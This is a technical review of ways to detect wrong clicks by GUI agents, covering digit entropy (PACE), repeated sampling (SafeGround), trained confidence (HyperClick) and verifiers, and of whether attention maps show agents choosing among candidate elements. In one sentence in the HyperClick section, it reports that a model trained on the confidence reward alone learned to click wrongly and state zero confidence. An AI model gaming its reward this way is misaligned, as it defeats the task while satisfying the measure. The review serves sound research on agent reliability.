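No published work appears to have measured how well the entropy of a GUI agent's attention predicts wrong clicks. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, compared their signal with twelve others, none of which uses attention. *GUI-ARP* (2025) uses the distribution of attention weights, but to choose where to crop.

The most direct evidence comes from questions about images. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the three models mentioned earlier, in which spread had almost no correlation with correctness. Entropy and the number of separate bright regions both predicted correctness at chance level in every model (AUROC 0.50), while agreement among ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81.

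In 22% of the correct answers, attention was widely scattered, often because the question was about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. In 15% of the wrong answers, attention was tightly focused on the right object, as when one model attended only to a chair and answered that there was no chair.

Mann and colleagues averaged each map over all heads and all words of the answer, which could have hidden a signal in particular heads. A network they trained on the averaged maps from every layer of LLaVA-1.5 did reach 0.725, so the maps contain some information about errors that their overall spread doesn't reveal. The results might also be different for clicks, because the answer is itself a location.

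*Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) describes another method for answering questions about images. One part of its uncertainty measure is an attention-based score for how much each word depends on the picture. Hiding the 10% of visual tokens that scored highest reduced the AUROC of the model's token probabilities from 0.687 to 0.569, while hiding random tokens reduced it to 0.629.

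### Repeating the click

SafeGround, from Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, ignores the model's internals and measures how much its clicks vary. It runs the model ten times with random sampling, counts the clicks in each 14-pixel patch, drops patches with less than 30% of the highest count and joins touching patches into regions. Each region's score S is its average share of clicks per patch, and p is that score divided by the total for all M regions. With S_(1) and S_(2) as the two highest scores, the three measures are

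$$U_{TA} = 1 - \frac{S_{(1)} - S_{(2)}}{S_{(1)}}, \qquad U_{IE} = -\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{m} p_m \log p_m, \qquad U_{CD} = 1 - \sum_m p_m^2$$

The first measures how close the top two regions are, with a separate rule for when there is only one region. The second is entropy rescaled to a maximum of 1, and the third is the chance that two random draws from the distribution p give different regions. SafeGround combines them with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

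If six of ten clicks land on the cart icon and four on the link, the measures are 0.67, 0.97 and 0.48, and the combined score is 0.62. The combined score has the same fault as entropy by patch. Ten correct clicks scattered over a wide button, in patches that don't touch, form ten regions and score close to the maximum.

The combined score had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.82 across six models on ScreenSpot-Pro. It beat average token probability in all four models where Wang and colleagues could compare the two. The other two models, both versions of GUI-Actor, had AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.82. Their results come closest to testing attention, because GUI-Actor uses its map to choose where to click. If the ten clicks were random draws from that map, their spread would roughly match the map's. But the paper describes the clicks only as repeated stochastic predictions, and GUI-Actor's map isn't the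 model's internal attention anyway.

SafeGround also uses the score to decide which clicks to accept, with a guarantee on the error rate. The user sets a maximum error rate, such as 34%. SafeGround then uses labelled examples to find the highest threshold that keeps the true error rate among accepted clicks below that maximum with 95% confidence. For example, if 20 of 100 accepted clicks were wrong, the upper bound on the true error rate would be about 28%, so the threshold would satisfy a maximum of 30% but not 25%.

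The guarantee holds only if future clicks resemble the labelled ones, and clicks in new software could easily differ. The proof also covers a single fixed threshold, but the procedure tries many and keeps the highest that passes, so the assurance may be somewhat weaker than 95%. In the experiments, average error rates stayed below the limits.

Even the strictest limit in the main results allows 34% of accepted clicks to be wrong, and for GTA1-7B no threshold met any limit below 46%. SafeGround reports when a limit is unattainable, but it can't make a weak model safe enough to approve payments.

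### Uncertainty in the digits

When an agent writes its click as text, it assigns a probability to every possible digit. In *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) expected a confident model that writes 6 to give 5 and 7 higher scores than 1 or 9. Their Peak Sharpness Score is meant to be higher when the scores form a high peak with smooth slopes on both sides.

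The formula doesn't quite do that. It averages the steps from one digit to the next, and these sums collapse so that only their end points remain. With v_0 to v_9 as the scores of the ten digits and m as the highest, the formula for a peak between 1 and 8 reduces to

$$\text{PSS} = m\left(m - \frac{v_0 + v_9}{2}\right)$$

The digits next to the peak drop out, so a strong rival at 2 has no more effect than one at 7, which is right beside the peak.

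The score still separates some errors from correct clicks on ScreenSpot:

| Model | Correct | Near miss | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShowUI-2B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| UGround-V1-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The differences between correct clicks and near misses were not statistically significant, and the standard deviations, at around 0.3, are larger than any gap in the table. Tao and colleagues conclude that in a near miss the model has recognised the right element and only misplaced the click. They also placed icons at random on desktop wallpapers, so they knew every icon's box and could check which one each click hit. In this test, the model's perplexity, a measure of uncertainty in its output, was 1.12 for correct clicks, 1.17 for near misses and 1.30 for clicks near another icon.

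Place-aware coordinate entropy (PACE), by Li, Wu and Meng, uses the whole distribution for each digit. It takes the entropy H_k of each digit and weights it by the digit's place value v_k:

$$\text{PACE} = -\frac{\sum_k v_k H_k}{\sum_k v_k}, \qquad v_k = 100,\ 10,\ 1$$

Because of the minus sign, higher values mean more confidence. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, changing the hundreds digit by one moves the click by a tenth of the screen, or 192 pixels on a 1920-pixel-wide screen, while changing the last digit by one moves it by about two pixels.

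Two clicks by the agent EvoCUA-8B in the statistics program Stata show the method's effect. In the correct click, the entropy was 0.19 for the hundreds digit and 2.29 for the units digit. In the wrong click, it was 2.06 for the hundreds and 0.27 for the units. A plain average over the digits gives 1.41 for the correct click and 0.92 for the wrong one, so the correct click looks less certain. Weighting the digits by place value gives 0.35 for the correct click and 1.90 for the wrong one, so the wrong click looks less certain.

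The weights are only a rule of thumb. If a button straddles the middle of the screen, the model may give similar probabilities to 498 and 502, so the hundreds digit is uncertain even though both answers are correct. PACE also helps less with near misses. Equal weights worked better in two of three agents when the error was under 50 pixels, while PACE worked better in all three when the error was 150 pixels or more. PACE requires each digit to be a separate token and the coordinates to be on a fixed scale, so it doesn't apply to agents that select patches.

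### Asking the model how sure it is

Agents can also state their confidence in words, but they are usually far too confident. HyperClick, the method in Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, trains a model to write a confidence value after each click. The reward for that value is

$$R = 1 - (\hat c - C)^2, \qquad C = \exp\left(-\tfrac12\left[\tfrac{(x-\mu_x)^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \tfrac{(y-\mu_y)^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right]\right)$$

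Here ĉ is the stated confidence, μ is the centre of the target's box and each σ is a quarter of the box's width or height. Outside the box, C is 0. Training adds a separate reward for hitting the target. With the confidence reward alone, the model learned to click in the wrong place and state a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to 2.1%.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) was 0.249 for HyperClick-7B and between 0.481 and 0.631 for three other models, two of them versions of UI-TARS. HyperClick's confidence was still off by about 25 percentage points on average.

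Part of this follows from the training target, which gives a correct click a confidence of 0.14 at the middle of a box's edge and 0.02 in the corner. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't present the value as a probability of success. Low calibration error also doesn't guarantee that confidence ranks clicks usefully. A model that is right 48% of the time and assigns every click a confidence of 48% has a calibration error of 0, but its confidence is the same for correct and wrong clicks.

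### The signals on a shared test

Li, Wu and Meng tested several of these signals on the same clicks from ScreenSpot-Pro. Each cell gives AUROC, then AUARC. Compute is given relative to a single prediction.

| Signal | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence from 1 to 10 | 0.395 / 0.337 | 0.423 / 0.489 | 0.463 / 0.143 | 1× |
| Model's probability that its click is correct | 0.435 / 0.365 | 0.760 / 0.731 | 0.736 / 0.293 | 2× |
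| Average token probability, whole response | 0.764 / 0.675 | 0.723 / 0.710 | 0.816 / 0.455 | 1× |
| SafeGround, combined score | 0.704 / 0.649 | 0.683 / 0.679 | 0.802 / 0.455 | 10× |
| Gap between the top two digits | 0.826 / 0.774 | 0.718 / 0.736 | 0.824 / 0.458 | 1× |
| Digit entropy, equal weights | 0.847 / 0.796 | 0.759 / 0.763 | 0.876 / 0.501 | 1× |
| PACE | 0.857 / 0.803 | 0.790 / 0.797 | 0.900 / 0.513 | 1× |
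| Perfect ranking | 1 / 0.879 | 1 / 0.912 | 1 / 0.592 | – |

PACE came first throughout. Most of its advantage comes from using the digits' entropy at all, and its lead over equal weights for EvoCUA-8B is within the margin of error. The paper labels the row for the top two digits Peak Sharpness Score, but the row doesn't use that score's original formula. The stated confidence comes from models without HyperClick's training, so it doesn't show how well HyperClick would do.

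SafeGround's weaker result here may come from a difference in which clicks the studies scored. Wang and colleagues scored one of the ten randomly sampled clicks, which is more likely to be wrong when the ten are scattered. Li, Wu and Meng scored the click the model makes without random sampling, which is probably closer to how an agent would run in practice.

Errors are harder to detect on easy screens. On ScreenSpot-v2, the AUROC of PACE ranged from 0.60 to 0.84 across eight agents. It was lowest for MAI-UI-8B, which makes only about 70 errors on that test. If a fifth to a third of the clicks counted as errors actually worked, as Yuan and colleagues' results suggest, then correctly rating those clicks as reliable would lower a signal's AUROC.

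### Declining, asking and checking

An agent that can decline to click needs a signal that catches wrong clicks without stopping too many correct ones. On ScreenSpot-v2, EvoCUA-8B avoided 36.7% of its wrong clicks by declining the 10% of clicks with the lowest PACE confidence. Since about 9% of its clicks were wrong, roughly two in three of the declined clicks would have been right.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, EvoCUA-8B's accuracy was 81.0% on the more confident half of its clicks. This figure can't cover all 1,581 targets, because the model hit only 35.2% of them, and accuracy would be 70.4% even if every hit fell in the more confident half. The analysis includes only clicks with valid three-digit coordinates, which evidently leaves out many failures.

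Even clicks made with very high confidence can be wrong. Across five agents, accuracy on the most confident 5% of clicks averaged 73.2%. PACE is good enough to justify declining to click where a pause does little harm, but an agent shouldn't rely on it to approve a payment.

When an agent asks the user which element to click, it needs to name the alternatives, and a single confidence score can't supply them. A user can answer "Did you mean the button under the lamp or the one under the chair?", but "I'm 62% sure" leaves them to work out the problem. SafeGround's regions could supply the alternatives, and so could an attention map summed by element. The map may be more useful for this than as a warning, though nobody seems to have tested it this way. The agent would also have to recognise when two candidates do the same thing, such as a cart icon and a cart link, to avoid asking users to choose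 between them.

A checker can work with a weaker signal, because a false alarm only uses some extra computing. When SafeGround passed uncertain cases to Gemini-3-pro, Holo1.5-7B's score rose from 52.4% to 58.7%, above the 53.3% that Gemini scored alone. The two models evidently miss different targets. GPT-6 Astra scores above 90% on the same test, so the main reason to use such a combination now is that it costs less than sending every case to the strongest model.

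The same model can also check its own click by looking again. UI-Zoomer (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) zooms in for a second look only when eight sampled boxes disagree or the model's token probabilities are low.

*VisCritic* (2026) presents a separate checker that compares the screen before and after a click. The full version adds 6.2 billion parameters. A lighter version takes 35 milliseconds and has an F1 score of 80.3%. The checker can help an agent recover from a wrong click but can't prevent an irreversible one.

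The signals also differ in what they require:

| Signal | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | Internal queries and keys | Extra memory, and the work of choosing heads |
| SafeGround | Clicks only | Ten predictions per click, and labelled examples |
| Peak Sharpness Score, PACE | Scores for each digit | Almost none |
| HyperClick | Ability to train the model | Training on 16 H100 processors, then a few extra tokens per click |

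SafeGround is the only one of these methods that outsiders could apply to a commercial agent that returns only clicks. It works poorly if the agent's clicks hardly vary from one sample to the next. For Holo1.5-3B, the AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.68 when the sampling was made less random and the clicks became more alike.

### Certain of the place, wrong about the action

Each of these signals mainly concerns where to click. If the agent's thought has already named the "Delete" button, the uncertainty in the coordinate digits is about where that button is. Any doubt about whether to delete something would have come earlier, while the agent was writing the thought. Generating only the coordinates again after a fixed thought also misses that doubt, so the agent would have to generate a new thought each time to reveal it.

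*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) sorts GUI agents' failures into four kinds. An agent may misunderstand the task or the next step, misread the state of the screen, overlook an operation that another action has to reveal first, or miss the element it meant to click. Only the last is a grounding error, so a signal based on location may not detect the other three.

*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) also found that agents that do well on ordinary tasks often keep going when an instruction is impossible or contradicts itself. Having the agent check the logic of the instruction and the evidence on the screen before it acts improved results in five agents. Zhang and colleagues consider reliable planning even more important than reliable clicking, but they have not extended HyperClick to planning.

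The consequences of a mistake also matter. A user may accept a 30% chance of opening the wrong menu but not a 1% chance of paying the wrong person. A "Pay now" button is often large and clearly labelled, so an agent can be almost certain of its location even when the user only wanted to know the price.

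## Whether the map shows a choice among candidates or the element already chosen

On the toy shop's page, one head gave the cart icon a weight of 0.44 and the text link 0.40. It is tempting to see such a map as evidence of deliberation, with the agent weighing up two elements before it settles on one. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Several elements have high weights at the same time.
2. These elements are alternatives that the model is comparing.
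3. The weights arise before the model has fixed its target.
4. Changing the weights changes which element the model chooses.

All four have to hold. Testing the last one requires experiments that change the model's internals, but we can check the others against existing maps, clicks and written thoughts.

### The runner-up is often the right element

Maps with several bright places are common, and the second-brightest is often worth clicking. *GUI-Actor* compares how often a model's top guess hits the target with how often at least one of its top three does. The GUI-Actor model, which scores all the screenshot patches at once, does much better with the two extra guesses. Models that write coordinates improve little, because sampling them three times mostly gives the same point. In one case the answer moved from (0.898, 0.667) to (0.899, 0.666), about two pixels across and one pixel up on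 a 1920 by 1080 screen.

Part of this difference comes from the form of the output. A ranked list includes each patch only once, whereas a model that samples coordinates can repeat its most likely answer. The second patch in the list may also be next to the first, in which case the extra guess corrects a near miss rather than finding a different element.

In one example, the instruction is "check shopping cart", and GUI-Actor's map marks two clearly separate elements, a cart icon at the top right of the page and the words "shopping cart" in the middle. Both are clickable, but the benchmark counts only a click on the icon as correct.

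GUI-Actor can pass its runners-up to a verifier, a separate model with 2 billion parameters. Its developers trained the verifier on 730,000 examples, each a screenshot with a red circle. The circle marks the element that fits the instruction in half of the examples, and a different element or a random point in the rest. The verifier answers "True" or "False", and its score is the probability of "True" divided by the total probability of the two answers.

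To place a click, GUI-Actor lists up to 20 of its highest-weighted patches as candidates, drops those with less than 20% of the top weight, and adds the weighted centre of each group of touching patches to the list. The verifier then checks a crop around each candidate, starting with the highest-weighted. It stops at the first candidate that scores above a threshold, which is 0.95 on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.8 on the easier tests. If none passes, GUI-Actor clicks the highest-scoring candidate.

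On the toy shop's page, the cut-off would be 20% of 0.44, or about 0.09. The icon, the link and the search box (0.10) would stay on the list, and the logo (0.06) would be removed. The verifier would check the icon first and probably accept it, in which case it would not check the link.

| Version of GUI-Actor | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, fully trained | 40.7% → 44.2% | 88.3% → 89.7% |
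| 2B, fully trained | 36.7% → 41.8% | 86.5% → 86.9% |
| 7B, original model frozen | 22.9% → 35.8% | 73.5% → 81.3% |
| 2B, original model frozen | 25.4% → 34.0% | 71.4% → 79.2% |

With the frozen 7B version, the verifier adds about 204 correct targets out of 1,581 on ScreenSpot-Pro. It can only pick from the candidate list, so for at least that many targets the right place was on the list but not at the top. For the fully trained version, the gain is about 55, nearly all of it on text. Accuracy rose from 55.8% to 60.7% on text but only from 16.4% to 17.6% on icons, or about seven more icons. The list may have contained other correct icons that the verifier missed, since a small verifier may also fail to recognise unfamiliar symbols.

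The right element was therefore often a runner-up, which supports the first step of the argument. However, GUI-Actor's map only supplied the candidates and the order in which a different network, the verifier, judged them.

### Why a second element can be bright

Two bright elements aren't necessarily competing candidates for the click. Both carts in the example above are clickable, so the model may have had no reason to choose between them. Instructions also often mention one element to say where another is. "Click the icon to the right of Save" should draw attention to the "Save" button because the model has to find it, but that button isn't a candidate for the click.

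Jahin and Parvez (2026), in *GUI-PRIMITIVES*, built a test from 497 pairs of such instructions. Both instructions in a pair use the same screenshot and the same reference element, such as "Save". The relation changes, for example from "left of" to "right of", which moves the correct target from one candidate element to another. In about half the pairs, other words in the sentence change too. A model that always clicks the most prominent element can therefore get at most one of the two right.

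They tested 19 models, the commercial ones in May 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, hit the target 31% of the time. Most clicks landed on neither candidate:

| Relation | Clicks on neither candidate | Correct share of clicks on either one |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right of | 83.2% | 90.3% |
| Above or below | 79.2% | 90.4% |
| Nearest or farthest | 92.4% | 89.1% |
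| First or second in a list | 60.3% | 82.0% |
| Same row or same column | 92.5% | 72.8% |
| Visible or hidden | 88.1% | 55.4% |
| Inside or outside | 91.9% | 54.8% |

When a click landed on one of the two candidates, it usually followed the relation word, except for "visible or hidden" and "inside or outside", where the models did no better than chance. The figure for rows and columns fell to 52.9% under a looser rule for assigning clicks, so Jahin and Parvez don't interpret it. If a map were bright over both candidates in one of the two chance-level groups, it would be hard to call that a comparison guided by the instruction, because the instruction had no measurable effect on which candidate the model clicked.

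Qwen2.5-VL-7B clicked almost the same place for both instructions in 37% of its failed pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 in 25% and GPT-5 in 24%. Jahin and Parvez conclude that the model ignored the relation word in these cases, but their definition of nearly identical clicks could include clicks meant for different elements. They count two clicks as nearly identical if they are closer together than a tenth of the screen's shorter side, which is 108 pixels on a 1920 by 1080 screen. In a quarter of the pairs, the two candidates are no more than about 90 pixels apart on such a screen.

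In another frequent error, which fits the "Save" button example, the click lands on or near the reference element itself. This happened in 28% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures and 21% of GPT-5's. An attention map for such a click could well have one peak on the reference element and another on its neighbour, because the instruction mentions both.

Jahin and Parvez also drew numbered marks on the two candidates and asked models to pick a number. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 30% to 87%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 22% to 57% and OS-Atlas-7B's from 10% to 52%. Picking a mark at random would score 50%, so only GPT-5 was clearly good at choosing between the candidates. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 40% with the marks. Without them, 62 of its clicks landed on a candidate, and 60 of those were on the right one, so its low score may come from trouble with the marks rather than an inability to tell the candidates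 apart.

An element's position can also make it bright. The models' clicks landed on one of the two candidates 2.7 times as often when the target was on the left as when it was on the right. Among those clicks, 97.2% were correct for "left of" and 71.7% for "right of". Jahin and Parvez suggest that models expect important controls on the left, as in many Western interfaces. If attention has the same bias toward the left, the left-hand element could be bright whichever one the instruction refers to.

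A second peak can also be an error that training hasn't removed, like the bright background patches that Chen and colleagues designed V2P to suppress. *Learning, Reasoning, Refinement* (2025), which presents an agent called CogniGUI, reports that maps from the agent's output tokens spread over irrelevant text and decoration, and that adding a component named SPOT made them more focused. The paper calls the result "human-like" and links it to better decision-making, but a more focused map alone doesn't show that the agent compared candidates.

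Jahin and Parvez recorded clicks, not attention, so we don't know how often their models' maps were bright over both candidates. A second peak is weak evidence that a model compared candidates, because equally valid targets, reference elements, position biases and training errors can all produce one.

### Attention before the first written token

A vision-language model runs the whole prompt through its layers before it writes anything, in a pass called the prefill. If the model compares candidates before it chooses a target, and it doesn't write a thought first, the comparison should be visible during the prefill.

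Lin, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Before Decoding?*, looked for it in Qwen3-VL-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro. They took the attention map of the prompt's last token, then a map at each step as the model wrote its coordinates. For each step t they calculated the map's centre μ and its variance:

$$\mu_t = \sum_i a_t(i)\, p_i, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \sum_i a_t(i)\, \lVert p_i - \mu_t \rVert^2$$

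Here p_i is the position of patch i and a_t(i) is its weight. The variance was high at the end of the prefill, fell sharply at the first decoding step and then stayed low. The heat maps show several plausible elements at first and a single region afterwards. When the model later clicked the wrong place, the centre of its attention stayed much further from the target throughout. The same pattern appeared in a second model, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, and on two other benchmarks.

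Lin and colleagues conclude that the model selects its target during the prefill and only refines the position as it writes. This is the closest published evidence for the deliberation argument, since attention covers several elements before any output exists. But an attention map's variance doesn't measure how many elements receive high attention, and a map with one real candidate can have a higher variance than a map with two. Two equal peaks 1,000 pixels apart have a variance of 250,000 square pixels, while a map with 90% of its weight on one button and 10% on an attention sink 2,000 pixels away has a variance of 360,000.

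Lin and colleagues also averaged the maps over all layers and heads, so two peaks could come from different heads or layers that each attend to one element. They acknowledge that variance and centre don't directly measure target selection and that unrelated regions can be bright too.

It is also unclear when the model makes its choice. Attention still covers several elements at the end of the prefill. The model may already have chosen by then, since the average includes early layers and may hide a choice made in later ones. It may also choose while producing the first token.

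Re-Prefill, Lin and colleagues' method for improving accuracy, partly tests whether the bright patches form a shortlist. It runs the prompt through the model a second time with the most attended patches from the first pass added in front. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 65.8% to 70.1%. Adding all the patches gave 69.4%, and adding random ones gave 69.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from the second pass, and choosing patches by attention produced about 16 more correct clicks than choosing them at random.

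A real shortlist should have helped more than that, but the test is crude. A patch passes if its weight is in the top fifth of all weights in at least a tenth of the layers. With 36 layers, about 95% of patches would pass if high weights fell at random in each layer. Attention isn't random, but the test probably still lets through many more than a few candidates.

In a smaller model, the last prompt token's attention barely singles out the target. *Decoupling What from Where* (Chauhan and Ilyasov, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B to write out positions on Android screens. On 120 of those screens, it measured how much of the token's image attention fell close to the target, where an even spread would put 2.6%.

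| Token whose attention they measured | Share near the target |
|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | about 4% |
| Token that produces the first digit of x | about 4% |
| Token that produces the first digit of y | 10% to 12% |

In this model, attention mostly shifted to the target after the x-coordinate was set. Chauhan and Ilyasov supplied the correct x for these measurements, which could have guided the attention. But the share of attention on the target was still around 9% when the model used its own x, so supplying the correct x explains only a little of the rise.

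They caution that their figures and those of Lin and colleagues aren't directly comparable, and that attention isn't the same as the flow of information. They averaged attention over all the heads in a single layer, which could have hidden a few heads that marked the target earlier. Attention was also a poor guide to accuracy in their models. Two versions put nearly the same share of attention near the target, but one clicked close to it on 25.8% of the screens and the other on 35.8%.

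### Thoughts that name the target

When an agent writes a thought before it clicks, an attention map taken at the coordinate tokens comes after the model has already named its target, as with TAG's written description. Any comparison among candidate elements would have to happen earlier, at the tokens of the prompt or of the thought before the target is named, and perhaps in the middle layers.

Researchers often treat the element an agent names in its reasoning as its intended target. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* classifies a wrong click as a grounding error only if the reasoning indicates the correct element. If the reasoning indicates a different one, the paper classifies the failure as an error in planning or in reading the screen.

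But the name doesn't always determine the click. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025) sorts the steps of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an agent for mobile screens, by whether the reasoning and the click are each correct. It calls a step with correct reasoning and a wrong click an execution gap, and a step with wrong reasoning and a correct click a reasoning gap. Reasoning gaps bear on when the agent chooses, because something other than the written reasoning must have led it to the right place.

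Execution gaps also occur in the spatial test. When Jahin and Parvez prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason about the relation first, it named the relation correctly but still wrote the wrong coordinates, like the model in *GUI-Perturbed* that misplaced the "Notifications" entry. Accuracy rose by half a point, which wasn't statistically significant.

A researcher could look for deliberation in an agent's written thought by recording the attention on each element as the model writes each word. If two candidates both had strong attention before the model named one, and attention on the other faded as it wrote the name, that would suggest a choice between them. No published study appears to have traced a GUI agent's attention this way. The nearest evidence comes from the strips of shapes and letters, where the model had picked a panel by the time it processed the word "star" in the question, before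 it wrote anything.

### Scoring every element before writing

The target may be available before the thought starts. In *Why Generate a Click?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) built web agents that choose an action without writing it. The agents use Qwen3-VL with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and every candidate element on the screenshot has a numbered box. Such an agent would normally write an action like click(6). The goal and the history come before the screenshot in the prompt, so the language model can use them when it processes each patch of the image.

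They first trained the agents on about 213,000 web steps. They then froze the models and trained small added modules, called decision heads, to predict the type of action, the target box and any text to enter. The target head uses a learned mixture of hidden states from five layers, written h̃ below. It pools the whole prompt into a summary vector u and averages the visual tokens in each box m:

$$v_m = \frac{1}{|P_m|}\sum_{i \in P_m} \tilde h_i, \qquad s_m = \frac{(W_B v_m) \cdot (W_Q u)}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad p_m = \frac{e^{s_m}}{\sum_n e^{s_n}}$$

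P_m is the set of visual tokens that the box touches, W_B and W_Q are learned matrices, and d_h is the length of the vectors being compared. For a click, the sum in the last formula covers every box on the screen. The agent's confidence is the product of the probabilities of the chosen action type, box and text. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the agent takes the action the heads chose. Otherwise, the model writes the action as usual.

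These are the success rates for the 4B agent. The first two tests score single steps, and WebArena scores whole tasks on working websites:

| Who decides | Mind2Web, unfamiliar websites | GUIAct, multi-step | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes every action | 40.9% | 56.1% | 12.5% |
| The heads decide every step | 37.9% | 54.7% | – |
| The heads decide if confidence is at least 0.9 | 42.3% | 55.9% | – |
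| The heads decide if confidence is at least 0.5 | 44.0% | 54.2% | 13.8% |

Even when the heads decided every step, they came within a few points of the written actions. The improvement on unfamiliar websites came almost entirely from typing (24.2% to 33.3%) and choosing from menus (14.8% to 39.8%). Accuracy on clicks hardly changed (45.8% to 46.0%). A good deal of information about which element to click is therefore present at the end of the prefill, before the agent writes anything.

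One version of the agent writes a thought before each action. Gan and colleagues trained this version and its heads together on MiniWoB++, a set of small, simple web tasks. With a threshold of 0.5, the heads acted alone on two-thirds of the steps, skipping the thought. The success rate rose from 51.0% to 51.5%, and the time per step fell from 1.56 to 0.70 seconds.

On most of these steps, the agent did just as well without the thought that would have named its target. This makes it less likely that the agent chooses its target by writing the thought, at least on easy tasks. But the training may have encouraged thoughts that justify a choice already made, because for 43% of the distinct training steps, the thought came from a model that had already been shown the correct action. Training the heads and the model together could also have made the target easier to read early.

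### Whether a ranking is a comparison

The target head scores each element's box separately, using only that box's tokens and the shared summary. The softmax then puts the scores on one scale, so the head ranks all the elements on the screen without directly comparing them. If we remove the search box from the toy shop's calculation, the icon's weight rises from 0.44 to 0.49 and the link's from 0.40 to 0.44, but the ratio between them stays the same.

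Scoring each box separately is enough for many instructions. An agent told to open the cart can check how well each box matches the word "cart" and choose the best match. But to click the cheaper of two lamps, it has to compare their prices. A head that scores boxes separately can get this right only if the model has already worked out which lamp is cheaper and stored the result in the boxes' tokens or the summary. Success on such instructions would therefore be evidence that the model made the comparison before the head computed its scores.

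Gan and colleagues break down their results by type of action, which doesn't separate instructions that require a comparison from those where matching a label is enough. When the heads decided a Mind2Web step on an unfamiliar website, they were right 68.6% of the time. The model's written actions would have been right on 60.3% of the same steps. The two must have disagreed on some of them, so the heads' scores can't be a plain record of how the model reached its own answer.

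### Two buttons and one changed word

An experiment could separate deliberation from the other explanations by using pairs of instructions like those of Jahin and Parvez and recording attention as well as clicks. Suppose a shop's page shows a lamp and a chair in the basket, each with a "Remove" button beside it. A table in a "Saved for later" list has an identical button. The two instructions are:

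- "In the basket, click Remove for the lamp"
- "In the basket, click Remove for the chair"

The screenshot comes first in the prompt, and no token can draw on later ones, so the language model's computation is identical for the two instructions until the last word. At the word "the", the model can't yet have picked the correct button, and both buttons in the basket are still possible targets. The table's button looks the same, but the words "In the basket" have already ruled it out.

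The researcher would record how much weight each head gives to each button, from the word "the" onwards. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Just before the last word | After the last word |
|---|---|---|
| The model keeps candidates open until it can choose | Both basket buttons are bright and the table's is dim | The weight moves to the named button |
| The buttons look alike | All three are bright | All three stay bright |
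| The model favours a position | The button in that position is brightest on every page | The same position stays bright, whichever item is named |
| The model finds the target only once it is named | No button stands out | Only the named button becomes bright |

The lamp and the chair should swap places on half the pages, to reveal any bias toward one position. The buttons should not sit inside larger clickable elements, because a larger box always collects at least as much attention as a box inside it. Gan and colleagues found that adding up the attention in each box failed on Mind2Web for this reason, since a larger box enclosed the correct one in 82% of the steps. The researcher should choose the heads using half of the pages and test them on the other half, to rule out heads that fit the pattern by chance.

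Even the first result in the table would show only that the model keeps both candidates available. Matching "lamp" to a picture of a lamp requires no comparison, so a second set of instructions should require one:

- "Of the two items in the basket, remove the one that is cheaper"
- "Of the two items in the basket, remove the one that is dearer"

Suppose the lamp costs $20 and the chair $80, and the researcher lowers the chair's price to $25 without changing anything else. The lamp is still cheaper, but by much less. If the model compares the prices, the score of the lamp's button may change even though nothing about the lamp has. The researcher has to use the score before softmax, because the lamp's weight after softmax would fall whenever the chair's score rose, whether or not the model compared the prices. As a control, the same price change should have little effect when the instruction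 is simply to remove the lamp.

This second set is also better for agents that write thoughts, because the instruction doesn't name the item. If attention is already concentrated on the lamp's button by the end of the prompt, a thought such as "The lamp costs less, so I should remove it" probably describes a choice the model has already made. If both buttons stay bright on the map until the model writes "lamp", the choice may take place during the thought. Moving the attention to the chair's button at that word could then test whether the click changes too.

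## Experiments that intervene inside the model

Only experiments that change something inside the model can test the explanation claim, and few exist for GUI agents. The most detailed one examined stored activations rather than attention, and it gave the agent only one element to click.

### Methods that read and methods that change

Activations are the vectors that a model computes for each token at each layer. To test whether an activation h contains a position, researchers use a linear probe. They fit a matrix W and an offset b so that Wh + b is as close as possible to the true x and y over many screenshots, then try the formula on new screenshots. If its predictions are accurate, the position can be recovered from h, but the model may never use it, as *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) points out.

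The logit lens also only reads activations, without changing them. It takes an activation from an earlier layer and applies the model's last step, which turns a vector into probabilities for the next token. This shows which digit the model would write if it stopped at that layer. The middle layers may hold information about the digit in a form that the last step can't decode, so the model may have already computed a digit that gets a low probability there.

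Activation patching changes the model's state. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on both, then rerun the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the shift.

With clicks, researchers can compare digits. Suppose the toy shop's agent starts its x-coordinate with 9 when told to open the cart and with 4 when told to search for a lamp. The logit difference (LD) is the score of 9 minus the score of 4, before softmax. The share of the difference that a patch restores is

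$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{search}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{cart}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{search}}}$$

If LD is 6 in the cart run, −4 in the search run, and 1 in the search run with an activation from the cart run, then R is 0.5.

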